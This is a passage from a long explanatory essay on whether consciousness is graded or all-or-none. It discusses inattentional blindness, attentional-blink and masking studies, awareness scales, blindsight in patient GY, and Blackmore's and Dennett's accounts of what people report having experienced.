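| 5 | 10,830 | Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29.0% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 | 0.45 |

All these sensitivities are reliably above zero except the two for side in experiments 4 and 5. Most are small. A d' of 0.12 corresponds to about 52 correct answers in 100 for someone with no preference for either colour. The high figure for colour in experiment 4 is probably inflated, because people who were counting white squares tended to guess that a shape they had missed was black, and most missed shapes were of the uncounted colour. Experiment 5 removed this problem by using colours that matched none of the squares.

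The criterion was positive every time, which means people were cautious about saying "yes". Nartker and colleagues suggest this is because people may doubt that what they saw counts as unusual, fear having to describe it, or worry that noticing it will look like neglecting the task.

The caution greatly affects the rate of blindness. In the fifth experiment, 71% of the people shown the extra shape said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those not shown it. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, the figures would have been about 84% and 16%. The share who missed the shape would have fallen from 29% to 16%, and in the fourth experiment, by the same calculation, from 57% to about 25%. These figures show how many people would say "yes" if they were less cautious, but not how many experienced the shape.

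### What the reviewers said

In the reviews that eLife published with the paper, one reviewer calculated a much smaller correction. In the first experiment, 68 of the 107 people who noticed nothing chose the correct side and 39 chose the wrong one. If guesses split evenly, about 39 of the correct answers were luck, which leaves 29 people who had seen something. Removing those 29 from the "blind" group shrinks it from 28.6% of participants to 20.9%. By this method, most people who said they noticed nothing were blind to the object.

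Nartker and colleagues reply that the calculation assumes each person either saw the line or saw nothing. They hold that people had different amounts of information about it, and that someone with a fair amount could still choose the wrong side. The results are compatible with both descriptions, because a group in which a few people saw the line and the rest saw nothing can have the same average sensitivity as a group in which everyone had a little information about it.

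The confidence ratings in the third experiment might have helped test a graded account, which predicts that people who are surest they noticed nothing should know least about the line. In general this was true. People with low confidence in their "no" were right about the side 60% of the time, compared with 51% for those with high confidence. However, the 204 people who gave the highest rating did better (d' = 0.34) than the 601 who gave the next highest (d' = 0.05). The reviewer suspected mistakes, since 18 of the 204 were also highly confident about which side the line was on, and 14 of those 18 were right. Without these 14, the group would probably have been at chance.

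Nartker and colleagues reply that few people misread the scale, because only 28 of the 2,677 people who were most confident that they had noticed something gave the lowest rating for its side. They also argue that the combination of answers is coherent, just as a radiologist can be 95% sure that there is no tumour and completely sure that any tumour would not be malignant. The analogy shows that the answers could make sense, but it gives no reason to expect the most confident group to outperform the next one.

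Another reviewer objected that many well-known studies already ask several questions. In one by Cohen and colleagues (2020), people explored virtual reality scenes in which colour was removed everywhere except where they were looking. The researchers accepted that someone had missed the change only after asking four increasingly specific questions, replaying the scene and pointing the change out. Nartker and colleagues reply that people can still be cautious in answering the four questions, and may not want to take back an earlier "no".

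The same reviewer asked whether a correct guess shows that anyone saw anything, since people also guess above chance about masked words that they deny seeing. Nartker and colleagues regard deliberate, correct judgements about an object as evidence of conscious perception unless there is a good reason to think otherwise, but they call this part of their conclusion tentative. This is the same dispute as whether to put the boundary where people stop discriminating or where they stop claiming to see. The experiments do establish that a "no" in these studies is weak evidence that the person perceived nothing at all. This removes much of the support that inattentional blindness gave to the thin view, but it does not show that the rich view is true.

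### From degrees of attention to degrees of consciousness

Nartker and colleagues recommend treating visual awareness as graded. Lopez considers an argument for the same conclusion that starts from attention:

1. Consciousness requires attention.
2. Attention comes in degrees.
3. Therefore consciousness comes in degrees.

As it stands, the argument does not show that consciousness comes in degrees. Voting requires a certain age, and age comes in degrees, but the right to vote does not. Lopez makes the point with a rival argument from Tim Bayne and colleagues, who say that consciousness requires a subjective point of view and that points of view do not come in degrees, so consciousness does not either. The two arguments have the same form and opposite conclusions, so at least one of them fails.

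Lopez therefore considers whether attention is part of what makes a state conscious, not just a precondition for it. Attention and consciousness cannot be identical, because people sometimes attend to things they are not conscious of. But if attention is part of consciousness, more attention might bring more consciousness.

Some of Lopez's evidence comes from the attentional blink, in which people tend to miss a target shown soon after another one and rate it as clearer when the gap is longer. The philosopher Matthias Michel has pointed out that a rating of "slight impression" is ambiguous. The person may have had a faint experience of the target, or a full experience of a faint target. On the second interpretation, attention changes what the person experiences, but consciousness is either present or absent.

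To meet this objection, Lopez turns to features of experience that are harder to treat as part of its content. One is its unity. A lifeguard scanning a beach is paying more attention than a bored student whose mind is wandering, and seems to have a more unified experience. Another is awareness of oneself as distinct from one's surroundings, which seems to be richer in animals with more sophisticated attention. Lopez thinks that the more of these links between attention and experience researchers find, the less plausible it becomes that consciousness itself is all-or-nothing.

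The links add less than this suggests, since someone who thinks consciousness is all-or-nothing can expect all of them. Similarly, being alive is arguably all-or-nothing, yet living things differ in size, health and strength, and food affects all three. The comparison across species also weakens the idea of a single scale. Lopez concedes that attention probably varies along several dimensions, such as sophistication and the amount of processing, and one kind of attention can be more sophisticated than another but involve less processing. This makes it unclear what it would mean for a person to pay more attention overall, and so what degree of consciousness should go with it.

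The first premise is also disputed. If Koch and Tsuchiya are right that people can be conscious of a scene without top-down attention, the argument fails. Lopez can answer that some less focused attention is always present, but this makes the premise hard to test.

Lopez does not claim to have ruled out the all-or-nothing view, and suggests that consciousness may be like mass. An object either has mass or does not, but it has mass because it has a particular amount, which can vary. Consciousness might likewise be all-or-nothing while the property that produces it comes in degrees. On that view, the person who felt the left foot only as a small part of a general bodily sense was conscious of it, however faintly, and those who had no feeling of it were not. A person with very little feeling in the foot would still find it hard to say which group they belonged to.

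## Words flashed at the limit of visibility, and blindsight

Someone who can barely feel their foot may not know whether to say they feel it. Vision researchers can study such borderline cases more precisely, because they control how long a word appears and what appears after it. Their experiments provide the strongest evidence for a sharp divide. As a word becomes easier to see, people often seem to go straight from seeing nothing to seeing the whole word. Global workspace theory explains why the brain might work this way.

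### Why brain activity might jump

Global workspace theory goes back to Bernard Baars, who proposed in 1988 that a content becomes conscious when many specialised systems can use it. Dehaene and colleagues later developed a neural version, which Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, summarise. For a word flashed on a screen, it works roughly like this:

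1. The word activates visual areas, which analyse its shapes and letters. A very brief word produces only weak activity.
2. If the person is attending to the word, signals from higher areas amplify this activity.
3. If the result is strong enough, it drives areas in the frontal and parietal lobes that have long-distance connections to the rest of the brain.
4. These areas send signals back to the visual areas, which become more active and send stronger signals forward again.
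5. The loop now sustains itself, and many systems, including those that produce speech, can use the word.

Dehaene calls the sudden start of this self-sustaining activity ignition. Ignition requires both attention and a strong enough stimulus, so a person can miss a clear word while attending to something else, or a faint one while looking for it.

The jump comes from the feedback in step 4. Nerve cells barely respond to weak input, respond much more as it grows, and then level off, so models of the brain usually give them an S-shaped response. Suppose that each trip round the loop changes the level of activity according to this rule:

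new activity = 10 / (1 + e^(5 − old activity))

Two flashes of slightly different strength then have very different outcomes.

| Trips round the loop | Activity after a weaker flash | Activity after a stronger flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

When activity is below 5, the loop returns less than it received, and the activity dies out. Above 5, it returns more, until the cells reach their limit. If the feedback is much weaker, with the 10 in the rule replaced by 3, activity fades after both flashes, so there is no jump.

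The same rule can explain why people see an identical word on some trials and miss it on others. Random variation in the brain might leave the activity at 4.9 on one trial and 5.1 on the next. The evidence varies smoothly, but the trials fall into two groups with almost nothing between them. This is a claim about brain activity. It is a further claim that experience begins where activity ignites, and experimenters have tested it by asking people what they saw.

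### Words in the attentional blink

In the attentional blink, people often miss the second of two targets if it comes soon after the first. In the version that Dehaene (2026) still shows in lectures, strings of letters such as KZWZ and HRQF flash up one after another. The first target is a string such as XOOX, and the second, which follows after a varying gap, is a word such as "cinq", French for "five". Participants then say how visible the word was and identify the first target.

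Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked participants to rate the visibility of words shown during the attentional blink on a continuous scale. Participants used the scale in an all-or-none way, whereas a gradual fading of awareness should have produced many ratings in the middle. They either identified a word in the blink as well as they identified words outside it, or did not detect it at all. Sergent and Dehaene proposed that the brain has two stable states at this point and that random variation determines which one it enters.

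The result is impressive because participants were free to report a partial impression and rarely did. Words that people saw during the blink were also no harder to identify, which would be surprising if many had been only half visible. Other researchers have found the same two-part pattern with masking, in which a second image hides the first by following it very closely. The P3, an electrical response of the brain, also follows the all-or-none pattern.

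### A scale with four steps

Overgaard, Rote and colleagues (2006) replied directly to Sergent and Dehaene in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* They compared ways of asking people what they had seen and concluded that there are different levels of conscious perception. The Perceptual Awareness Scale, which Overgaard developed with Thomas Ramsøy in 2004, has become the usual tool for studying such levels. Del Pin, Sandberg and colleagues (2017) give the scale's four steps in *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures that influence perception*.

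| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1. No experience | No impression at all, and every answer feels like a guess |
| 2. A weak experience | A feeling that something appeared, but nothing more specific |
| 3. An almost clear experience | Some aspects are more vivid than others, and the person feels almost certain |
| 4. A clear experience | No ambiguity and no doubt about the answer |

People who use this scale often choose the middle steps. Their ratings rise gradually as the stimulus gets stronger, and their accuracy rises with their ratings. Del Pin and colleagues report a suggestion that the earlier scales caused the all-or-none pattern. On a 21-point scale labelled only at the ends, point 9 has no defined meaning, so people may drift towards the ends.

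The four-step scale could push people the other way, because two of its four options describe unclear experiences. Del Pin and colleagues also trained participants by asking, for example, why they had pressed 2. Training might explain why people use the middle steps, but not why their accuracy rises with each step. In one of the experiments, 16 people judged which of two lines was longer. They were right 48% of the time when they reported no experience, 71% after a weak experience, 93% after an almost clear one and 97% after a clear one.

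Someone who believes in a sharp divide can still explain these figures. A person with a weak experience may have clearly seen one fragment of the display, which was enough to answer correctly on some trials but not on others. Average accuracy would then fall between chance and perfect.

Del Pin and colleagues designed their study to test this. Three notched circles surrounded the lines, and on half the trials the notches faced inwards, so that people saw a triangle that was not there. The triangle's sloping sides make the upper line look longer. The researchers assumed that people see the triangle only if they take in all three circles, so a clear view of one fragment should have no effect. When the lines were equal, the triangle had no effect on people who reported no experience, but it nearly doubled the odds that those who reported a weak experience would choose the upper line. The effect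 was much stronger after clearer experiences.

This supports the idea that people can see a whole figure faintly. Del Pin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on their main assumption is divided. Another difficulty is that the definition of a weak experience excludes any specific content, yet people judged the lines well above chance after reporting one. Either they used the rating more loosely than the definition allows, or information they were not aware of helped them.

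### How one continuous quantity can look like two states

Other evidence for all-or-none awareness comes from experiments that measure errors. A person sees a coloured square and then picks its colour from a wheel. Most answers fall close to the true colour, but some land anywhere on the wheel. Researchers often describe the answers with a mixture model, which assumes that the person saw the colour more or less precisely on some trials, and saw nothing and guessed on the rest.

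In 2014, Christopher Asplund and colleagues applied this model to the attentional blink. The blink increased the share of guesses but did not change the precision of the other answers, so the researchers concluded that a colour either reached awareness or did not. Other researchers obtained similar results with different methods.

Cohen, Keefe and Brady (2023), in *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum*, showed that a single quantity could produce the same errors. In their model, every colour on the wheel receives a signal, and the person reports the colour with the strongest one:

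signal for colour x = d′ × f(x) + noise

Here d′ is the strength of the person's impression, and f(x) is how similar colour x looks to the true one, from 1 for the true colour down to about 0. Similarity drops steeply with distance on the colour wheel, then levels off. If the square was purple, a shade 5 degrees away looks clearly more similar to it than one 35 degrees away, but colours 120 and 150 degrees away look equally unlike it.

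When d′ is large, purple or one of its neighbours almost always has the strongest signal, but as d′ gets small, noise often gives the strongest signal to an unrelated colour. Because the unrelated colours are all equally dissimilar to purple, these errors spread evenly around the wheel, just as random guesses would. The mixture model treats these trials as ones on which the person saw nothing, although in the continuous model the person had some information on every trial.

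Cohen and colleagues reanalysed data from 97 people and tested another 15 themselves. The data came from four methods:

- In the attentional blink, people reported the colour or the tilt of the second target. The continuous model gave the better account of 27 of the 28 people in Asplund's study, and of 9 of 12 in another.
- In masking, the new experiment, people reported the tilt of a striped patch shown for about 17 milliseconds. The estimated d′ fell steadily, from 2.6 to 0.7, as the gap before the mask shrank from 83 to 33 milliseconds. The continuous model was better for 14 of 15 people.
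- In a version of George Sperling's memory task, ten patches disappeared and a cue then showed which one to report. The original researcher had concluded that such memories "die a sudden death". The continuous model was better for five of seven people.
- In retro-cuing, a cue drew attention to the place where a patch had appeared, sometimes after it had gone. The continuous model was better for 15 of 17 people.

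These comparisons score a model higher for fitting the data and lower for each extra parameter it estimates. Across all the data, the mixture model needed 876 parameters to fit about as well as the continuous model did with 474, so much of the continuous model's advantage comes from its simplicity. Adding occasional pure guesses to the continuous model did not improve the fit for any participant enough to justify the extra parameter.

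Another result, which does not depend on that penalty, is that guessing and imprecision always rose and fell together in the 24 conditions that involved tilt. They followed almost exactly the curve that the continuous model predicted in advance. If they were separate, some conditions should have produced many guesses but otherwise precise answers, and others few guesses but imprecise answers. The curve also explains why earlier studies disagreed, since a drop in strength mainly reduces precision when people are doing well and mainly adds guesses when they are doing badly.

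The title says that awareness is graded, but the experiments measured what people could report about a colour or an angle, not how visible it was. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that awareness could still be all-or-none, with a sudden ignition that admits information of any quality. Given their analysis, these studies of errors no longer support all-or-none awareness, but the analysis does not explain the 2004 result, in which people rated the visibility of words.

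### All-or-none parts and graded wholes

Several researchers have tried to show that both sides are right. Sid Kouider and colleagues proposed the partial awareness hypothesis in 2010. The brain analyses a written word at several levels, from brightness through simple features and letters to the whole word. Awareness of each level is all-or-none, but a person can be aware of some levels and not others. Someone might see a B and an A clearly but not the word "bat". That person would choose a middle rating, although every part of their experience was either present or absent.

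Windey and Cleeremans think this works for words but not for colours. They argue that people experience simple features in a graded way, but experience meaningful things such as words in an all-or-none way. Suppose someone sees 5%, 50% or 95% of the dots that make up the word "BOW" in red letters. They see the same red each time, and red shades gradually into orange. But at some point the letters become a word, and no word is halfway between "bow" and "box".

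This would explain much of the disagreement. Sergent and Dehaene used words and found a jump, whereas Cohen and colleagues used colours and tilted patches and found a continuum. Windey and Cleeremans tested the idea by giving people different tasks with the same stimuli. Accuracy and visibility ratings rose more abruptly when people categorised a number than when they categorised its colour. In a later study, people used the middle ratings more often in the simpler task, but another study, which compared colours with words, did not find this pattern.

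But the argument from "BOW" shows only that words are separate categories and colours are not, which is a fact about what people see. A person could have a faint experience of a whole word, or be fully aware of a colour halfway between red and orange. An abrupt rise in visibility ratings may therefore show that people recognise words suddenly, not that they become conscious of them suddenly.

Noel, Faivre and colleagues (2019), in *Multisensory perceptual awareness*, asked whether a brain that ignites could still produce graded behaviour. They built simple computer networks with an auditory area, a visual area and an area that combined the two. Following global workspace theory, they treated feedback from the combining area as necessary for awareness. Networks with feedback to both sensory areas responded fastest to a sound and a light presented together, those with feedback to only one responded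 more slowly, and those with no feedback responded slowest.

The researchers then tested 29 people for ten hours each. They presented a barely detectable sound and light together, followed by a touch, and participants responded as fast as they could to the touch's location. Reaction times when participants noticed only the sound or only the light fell between those when they noticed both and those when they noticed neither. Noel and colleagues take this as evidence for graded experience. But someone who heard the sound and missed the light may have been fully conscious of one and not at all of the other, as the partial awareness hypothesis would predict. The experiment shows that in-between behaviour is compatible with all-or-none mechanisms, so researchers cannot infer from graded reaction times that ignition is absent.

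### A faint experience, or an experience of something faint

Michel's objection to the rating "slight impression", that it could mean a faint experience or a full experience of something faint, applies to all these scales. Beauny, de Heering and colleagues (2020), in *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images*, explain why more careful measurement doesn't remove it. Some researchers have suggested measuring how steeply visibility ratings rise as the stimulus gets stronger, with a gentle slope indicating graded consciousness and a sudden step indicating all-or-none consciousness. Beauny and colleagues reply that a gentle slope would also appear if consciousness were all-or-none and its content gradually became clearer.

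If the evidence itself jumps, as it does when the brain ignites, ratings will also jump, even if consciousness has no boundary and simply follows the evidence. The 2004 result therefore fits global workspace theory well, but it does not rule out intermediate degrees of consciousness that rarely occur during the blink.

Beauny and colleagues assume that consciousness is all-or-none, arguing that being conscious of more is different from being more conscious. They used a device that can show a picture for a few millionths of a second, so they did not need a mask. Forty-five students decided whether each picture showed a natural or an urban scene, and said whether they had seen nothing, had seen something without identifying it, or had identified the scene. The students were right more often than they would have been if they had only guessed whenever they had not identified the scene. Beauny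 and colleagues conclude that people can categorise scenes unconsciously. However, the result would be the same if students sometimes had a faint idea of the scene but were not sure enough to say so.

Megan Peters and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau tried to avoid this problem by asking people to bet on their answers instead of describing their experience. As Phillips reports, they looked for a level at which people could judge the tilt of a pattern better than chance but could not bet better than chance, and found none. Whenever people could judge the tilt, their bets showed that they had some idea whether they were right. Because of such results in healthy people, the case for unconscious perception relies heavily on blindsight.

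### Guessing correctly without seeing

Blindsight occurs after damage to the primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. People with this damage say they are blind in the corresponding part of their field of view, but some can guess surprisingly well about things shown there. The neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz introduced the term.

*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early experiments in which a patient called DB had to guess where a light had flashed. His guesses matched the light's position weakly when he moved his eyes to it, but very clearly when he reached for it with a finger. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance.

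The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex on the left side after a traffic accident at age eight. He said that he had lost all vision to his right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp posts. Yet in some tests he could tell almost perfectly which way something was moving in that region.

Many researchers take such cases as proof that people can make deliberate, accurate choices about things they do not consciously see. If so, conscious and unconscious perception clearly differ, and good performance doesn't show which one a person has. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel discusses why this matters for the contrast method. People usually have stronger evidence on "seen" trials than on "unseen" ones, and an experimenter may want to remove that difference to isolate consciousness. But if consciousness simply is a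 strong signal, this makes no more sense than studying the effect of people's height while holding the length of their bones constant. Michel and Lau answer that blindsight shows that signal strength and consciousness can vary separately, but Schwitzgebel finds this answer too simple.

### Weak vision and a cautious criterion

Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that people with blindsight see consciously in the "blind" region, but so poorly and so strangely that they decline to call it seeing. Researchers have made similar suggestions since the 1980s. In signal detection terms, these patients have some sensitivity but a very cautious criterion.

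Suppose that someone has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 2. The formulas for d′ and c imply:

z(hits) = d′/2 − c = −1

z(false alarms) = −d′/2 − c = −3

This person says "yes" to only 16% of flashes and to about 0.1% of empty trials, so a doctor would probably conclude that they cannot see the flashes. If they instead had to say which of two intervals contained a flash, they would not need a criterion, because they could choose the interval that gave more evidence. With the same sensitivity, they would be right about 92% of the time.

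GY's results look much like this. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion was about 2 when he had to say "yes" or "no", and close to 0 when he had to choose between two intervals. For moving stimuli, his sensitivity in the two tasks was perfectly correlated. They concluded that, for these stimuli, blindsight seemed to be no more than a difference in criterion.

For stationary stimuli, GY was more sensitive when choosing between intervals than when answering "yes" or "no", even after the standard correction for having two intervals to compare. The control participants showed no such difference. Supporters of unconscious perception think this shows that GY could use information for guessing that was not available for conscious detection. Phillips adopts another explanation, which Azzopardi and Cowey themselves later proposed. If GY's criterion varied from trial to trial, the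 formulas would underestimate his sensitivity in the yes-or-no task, because they assume a constant criterion.

Weiskrantz also pointed out that when experimenters make a task equally hard on both sides by showing weaker stimuli on the good side, patients still report awareness only on the good side. Phillips replies that people can do a task equally well by seeing different things. A colour-blind person can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lit lamp, and a person who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour.

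Something similar may happen in healthy people. In 2006, Lau and Richard Passingham found that people identified a masked shape equally well whether the mask came 33 or 104 milliseconds after it, but reported seeing it less often at the shorter delay. Other researchers pointed out that people see the shape and mask fused into one object at 33 milliseconds but as two objects at 104. They can identify the shape from the fused object, but may not want to say they saw it.

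In another test, GY had to say where a striped pattern had not appeared, which should be easy for anyone who can see the pattern. With clear patterns on the blind side, he wrongly chose the pattern's own location 62% of the time, almost as often as when the task was to choose that location (64%). The experimenters concluded that he had no conscious information about the patterns. Phillips suggests that GY chose the side with the stronger signal unless he saw the pattern, in which case he chose the other side. If he had a very cautious standard for "seeing", he would rarely switch, so he would choose the pattern's location about as often as in the ordinary task.

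Phillips also points out that this result is hard to explain as unconscious perception. GY made slow, deliberate choices in both tasks. If he could use information to choose a side, it is unclear why he could not use it to choose the opposite one.

### The reply from Michel and Lau

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, agree that some patients have some experience in the blind region, especially of fast, high-contrast movement. They argue that this matters only if the experience explains the patients' success at guessing. A person cannot tell from a vague feeling that something has happened whether a line is horizontal or vertical.

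Their main evidence is a 2011 study by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, including Lau. GY could tell stimuli apart equally well on both sides, yet he reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides. If he had been cautious in general, or worried about losing money, he should have bet less on the blind side. But his bets on the blind side matched less closely whether he was right. Michel and Lau infer that he knew he was good at the task but could not tell on which trials he was right.

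The bets support Phillips's view less than the yes-or-no answers do, because a cautious standard for using the word "aware" does not explain why the bets tracked GY's accuracy poorly. Phillips can say that a strange, degraded experience is hard to judge. Michel and Lau respond that GY had lived with his condition for years and taken part in many such studies, and that people can learn to use very unusual experiences, such as those produced by devices that convert images into touch. They also ask why patients would set very different criteria for different places in the blind region, when healthy people find it hard to keep separate criteria for two locations.

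Michel and Lau argue that blindsight could be unconscious even if it is an effect of the criterion. They distinguish two criteria. A response criterion determines when a person says "yes", and instructions or rewards can change it. A perceptual criterion determines when a signal in the brain produces any experience. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but people do not constantly see faint elephants, so some signals must be too weak to produce an experience. On this view, damage to the visual cortex leaves GY with signals that he can use for guessing but that fall below his perceptual criterion. A patient without experience would also have no fixed reference for their answers, which would explain why GY's response criterion shifted for stationary stimuli.

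There is independent evidence that some changes in criterion affect what people see. When two discs cross on a screen, for example, a sound at the moment they meet makes them seem to bounce off each other. Signal detection analysis treats this as a change of criterion, but people's later perception of similar events also changes, as it does when they have really seen a bounce. Researchers have also shifted the criterion of mice, with little effect on their sensitivity, by stimulating neurons in the visual cortex. These findings show that perceptual criteria are possible, but not that GY has one, since signal detection theory alone cannot tell a perceptual criterion from a response criterion.

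Both accounts are compatible with a sharp divide. A perceptual criterion is a sharp line on a continuous scale of signal strength. Phillips could also accept such a line, as long as GY's signals fall on the conscious side.

### Asking the patient differently

The wording of the question changes what patients report. GY often denies seeing stimuli that he says he is "aware" of. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked about awareness instead of seeing, he said yes across nearly all of the region that had seemed blind. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) mentions other patients who do better when asked to report awareness.

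In *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues tested a patient called GR. The first two experiments produced the usual signs of blindsight, but in a third, GR's correct answers seemed to depend on degraded conscious vision. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) reports that blindsight and many findings of unconscious perception in healthy people seem to disappear when participants use graded scales such as the four-step one. It does not rule out blindsight or unconscious perception.

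A graded scale may detect experience that a yes-or-no question misses. It may also encourage people to choose "a weak experience" because they know from some other cue that something has appeared. Michel and Lau think patients may notice their own eye movements, for example. They cite a patient, SL, whom Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested with different measures of awareness in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*. According to Michel and Lau, SL reported awareness on more than half the trials while performing at chance in four of the five tasks. This suggests that she was aware of something other than the feature she had to identify. The result also makes ratings on the scale poor evidence in GR's case, since a report of weak experience does not show that the experience guided the answer.

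### What would prove that processing is unconscious

The same dispute arises in research on healthy people. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *New methods, old questions*, trace it to the choice between the subjective and objective thresholds. When people can discriminate a word they deny seeing, researchers who rely on reports count this as unconscious perception, and those who rely on performance count it as conscious.

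Researchers who rely on performance therefore look for stimuli that people cannot discriminate at all but that still affect them, for example by speeding up their response to a related image. They then have to prove that people's sensitivity was exactly zero, but failing to detect any sensitivity doesn't prove there was none. A common solution is to exclude everyone who scored above chance on the test of awareness. Prieto, Montoro and colleagues (2025) explain why this misleads in *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing*. Scores on such a test depend partly on luck, so some of the people who scored at chance could see the stimuli a little but were unlucky. They stay in the "unaware" group, where they may produce the effect.

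Relying on performance would also mean counting a light sensor that detects flashes as conscious. Relying on reports avoids this problem, but reports depend on each person's criterion for saying they saw something. Asking for a report after every trial catches moments of awareness that a test at the end would miss, but the extra task tends to make people more cautious.

Whether a study finds unconscious processing can depend on how it measures awareness and analyses the results. One group showed people shapes made of smaller shapes, such as a square made of little triangles, and asked them to rate visibility after every trial. They concluded that people process the small shapes unconsciously but need consciousness to group them into the large one. Jimenez and colleagues measured awareness separately, by testing whether people could tell the shapes apart, and concluded that people can group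 the small shapes unconsciously. Prieto and colleagues then combined the measures of awareness in four experiments. The measures agreed closely, but different ways of analysing them still led to different conclusions about how much processing was unconscious.

Some researchers now propose that conscious perception should be the default explanation until ruled out. In *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, Michel argues that this caution has gone too far, and that standard procedures would often miss unconscious perception if it existed. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* applies Phillips's more general argument to blindsight. Better measurement can establish how sensitive GY is and where his criterion lies, but not whether signals below that criterion are experiences. Michel and Lau similarly challenge their critics, arguing that if the criterion by definition affects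 only what people say, no experiment could show that two people with equal sensitivity have different experiences.

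## What people say they were conscious of a moment ago

People in vision experiments know they will be asked what they saw, so they watch for the flash and judge it straight away. In everyday life the question usually comes after the event, if at all. The psychologist Susan Blackmore has spent years asking herself what she was conscious of a moment ago. She concludes that there is often no answer, because people attribute consciousness to their perceptions and actions only when they ask about them.

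### A glance at a watch

Blackmore (2016), in *Delusions of consciousness*, describes climbing a steep hill on uneven steps and attending to the changing rhythm of her feet. She asked herself whether she was conscious now, and answered that she was conscious of the climbing. Then she asked what she had been conscious of a moment ago. She thought first of the rhythm, then of the crunch of her feet, her heavy breathing and the sun on her shoulders, which she had not noticed until she asked. Then she remembered that two steps earlier she had looked at her watch, seen that it was nearly noon and decided that she was on schedule. The memory was vivid and included the position of the watch's hands, but it seemed to come into her consciousness only because she had asked.

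Blackmore remembers something that did not seem conscious at the time, but drivers often have the opposite experience. Someone arrives home and can recall nothing of the last few miles, although they must have seen the bends and the traffic lights to get there safely. They may have seen the road consciously and then forgotten it, rather than driven unconsciously. If a passenger had asked about the lorry in front, they could probably have described it.

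Blackmore considers several ways to decide whether her glance at the watch was conscious. She could recall the glance in detail, which suggests that she was conscious of it, but she recalled it only after asking herself the question, which suggests that she was not. She also did not remember intending to look, but she might have intended to and forgotten.

Attention doesn't determine which activity was conscious either. If attention is the share of mental resources a thing receives, reading a watch and climbing uneven steps must both have taken a good deal of it, and Blackmore sees no reason to think that one took far more than the other. The same is true of steering a car while thinking about work.

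A defender of global workspace theory could answer that the brain broadcast the climbing widely but not the glance. Blackmore replies that the glance also had wide effects. If she had wondered at the top of the hill what time it was, she would have known it was just after noon. The defender must then explain why this did not count as broadcasting.

Defenders might explain this by calling the content "preconscious", a term Dehaene, Sergent and others use for content that is not in the workspace but could still enter it. The glance might have left a trace that entered the workspace when Blackmore asked her question. This explanation fits her seeing the watch better than it fits her comparing the time with her plans and judging that she was on schedule, because theorists usually credit that kind of flexible use to the workspace.

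### What the question adds

Blackmore's own explanation is that the brain runs many processes in parallel, none of them conscious or unconscious in itself. When she asks what she is conscious of, her brain briefly builds a model of a self who is having experiences and links some of the processes to it. After her first question on the hill, her brain linked only the climbing to this self. After her second, it also linked the breathing, the sunlight and the watch. When she stopped asking, the model disappeared and the processes carried on separately.

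Much of the support for this comes from introspection. In *Turning on the light to see how the darkness looks*, Blackmore (2012) recalls asking students whether they were conscious now. Many said the question felt like waking up. When they then wondered whether they had been conscious a moment before, some thought they must have been, because they had been awake and thinking all day. Others thought they could not have been, because something had changed when she asked.

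Blackmore also asked herself the question during long periods of Zen meditation. She would find that she seemed to have been hearing traffic, including a loud lorry that had already gone, and a cat purring beside her, all separately from the grass she had been looking at. In a short popular essay, she adds William James's example of a person who notices a clock chiming only at the fourth stroke but can count back to the three before it.

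Blackmore acknowledges that one person's introspection is limited evidence. Her years of meditation may also have changed what she notices in her own experience. The people who wore beepers for Schwitzgebel were asked much the same question at random moments. They usually had an answer, though they disagreed about how much they experienced. Blackmore could say that these answers were themselves attributions prompted by the beep. That is possible, but her view would then fit clear answers and puzzled ones equally well.

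### A spot that turns green too early

Blackmore's view owes much to an argument that Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne made in *Time and the Observer* (1992). They began with illusions in which a later event changes how an earlier one seems.

In 1976 Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau flashed a red spot and then, 200 milliseconds later, a green spot in a different place. People saw a single spot move across and abruptly turn green about halfway. But the green spot had not yet appeared when the moving spot would have been halfway, so the brain could not have produced the change of colour until later. Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two ways this could happen.

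On the first account, called Orwellian after the ministry that rewrites history in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, people experience a still red spot and then a still green one. A fraction of a second later, a false memory of a moving spot replaces their memory of both. On the second account, called Stalinesque after Stalin's staged trials, the brain holds back the red spot until the green one arrives, then adds the movement. People experience the moving spot only after this editing, and they remember the experience correctly.

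Reaction times seem to favour the Orwellian account, but they are also compatible with the Stalinesque one. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that people who had to press a button as soon as they saw red would do so about equally fast whether or not a green spot followed. They would start to respond before the green spot appeared, so it seems they must already have been conscious of the red one. On the Stalinesque account, though, the red spot could have triggered the press unconsciously, with the experience coming afterwards.

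The same two explanations could also apply to masking. If a ring appears shortly after a disc, people report only the ring, but when they have to guess whether there were two stimuli, they do much better than chance.

| Observation | Orwellian account | Stalinesque account |
|---|---|---|
| People report a moving spot that changes colour | They misremember what they experienced | They correctly report what they experienced |
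| People respond quickly to the red spot | They consciously saw a still red spot | They responded to it unconsciously |
| People deny seeing the disc but guess well | They saw the disc and forgot it | They never saw it, but it influenced their guess |

People cannot settle the question by looking inward, because on both accounts they end up with the same memory. Brain recordings might show when the brain detected green and when it added the movement, but both accounts can fit the same recordings. They differ only on whether the change came before or after the moment of consciousness. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that at this scale there is no such moment.

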